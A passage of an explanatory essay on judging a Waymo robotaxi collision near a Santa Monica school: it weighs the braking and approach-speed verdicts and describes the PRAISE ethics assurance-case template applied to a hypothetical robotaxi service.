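The verdict on the braking deserves more confidence than the verdict on the approach. The braking would look bad only if Waymo were wrong about its own sensor data. The verdict on the approach relies on a judgement about careful drivers that nobody has checked, and a speed log could strengthen or weaken it. If the log showed 17 mph inside the 15 mph zone, that verdict would no longer need the word "probably".

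Recording the dissent also stops people from treating an answer to one question as an answer to the other. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* describes how some people in the city called for Waymo to suspend its service after the crash, while some local advocates defended the company. Someone impressed that the taxi slowed from 17 mph to 6 and someone appalled that it was going 17 mph there may agree on all the facts.

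Other cases will need a different standard in the third row. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reports that in October 2026 regulators began to look into whether Tesla's driverless taxis exceed posted speed limits near schools. The standard there is the posted limit, so accurate speed logs could settle most of the question without any model of a careful driver.

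### Arguing for a whole service

Neither entry in the table covers whether Waymo should be running taxis past schools at drop-off time at all. Safety engineers argue about questions this broad by writing an assurance case, in which a main claim is supported by smaller claims, each supported by evidence. *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) adapts this method to ethics. It presents a template called PRAISE and illustrates it with an imaginary robotaxi service.

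The main claim in PRAISE is that using a particular system for a given purpose and in a given setting is ethically acceptable. To support it, the developer has to show, for each group of people the system affects, what benefits the group gets, that the remaining risk to it is tolerable, and that any limits on people's control over their own lives are tolerable too. The developer also has to make an argument about justice, showing that the benefits, risks and limits are fairly distributed across the groups. Transparency supports all of these arguments, because outsiders need to see the evidence to check them.

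For a robotaxi service on 24th Street, the groups would include passengers, other drivers, and the children who walk to school. Passengers get a convenient ride and choose to take the risk. The children bear a risk from every taxi that passes, and most of them get nothing in return except, perhaps, a street with fewer bad human drivers. Waymo could argue that this benefit is large, but it would need evidence about its cars near schools in particular, where citywide crash figures are not much help. The collision counts against the claim that the remaining risk to children is tolerable, and Waymo has to respond by changing the approach speed or showing that the speed was already right.

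PRAISE assesses the use of a system, so a service could pass even if one of its cars made a terrible decision. Its robotaxi example is hypothetical, so it shows how the parts of an argument fit together but doesn't test whether any real service could supply the evidence. The template also doesn't determine how much risk to a child is tolerable or how many convenient journeys would justify that risk. People have to decide that, and a neat diagram of claims can make a contestable decision look like an engineering result.

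The most practical worry is that the company writing the argument wants to launch a service, so it will look for evidence that supports its claims and may not look as hard for a street where those claims fail. An independent reviewer with access to the same logs should therefore write the opposing case. In the 24th Street case, that reviewer would first ask for the taxi's speed at the end of the 15 mph zone.
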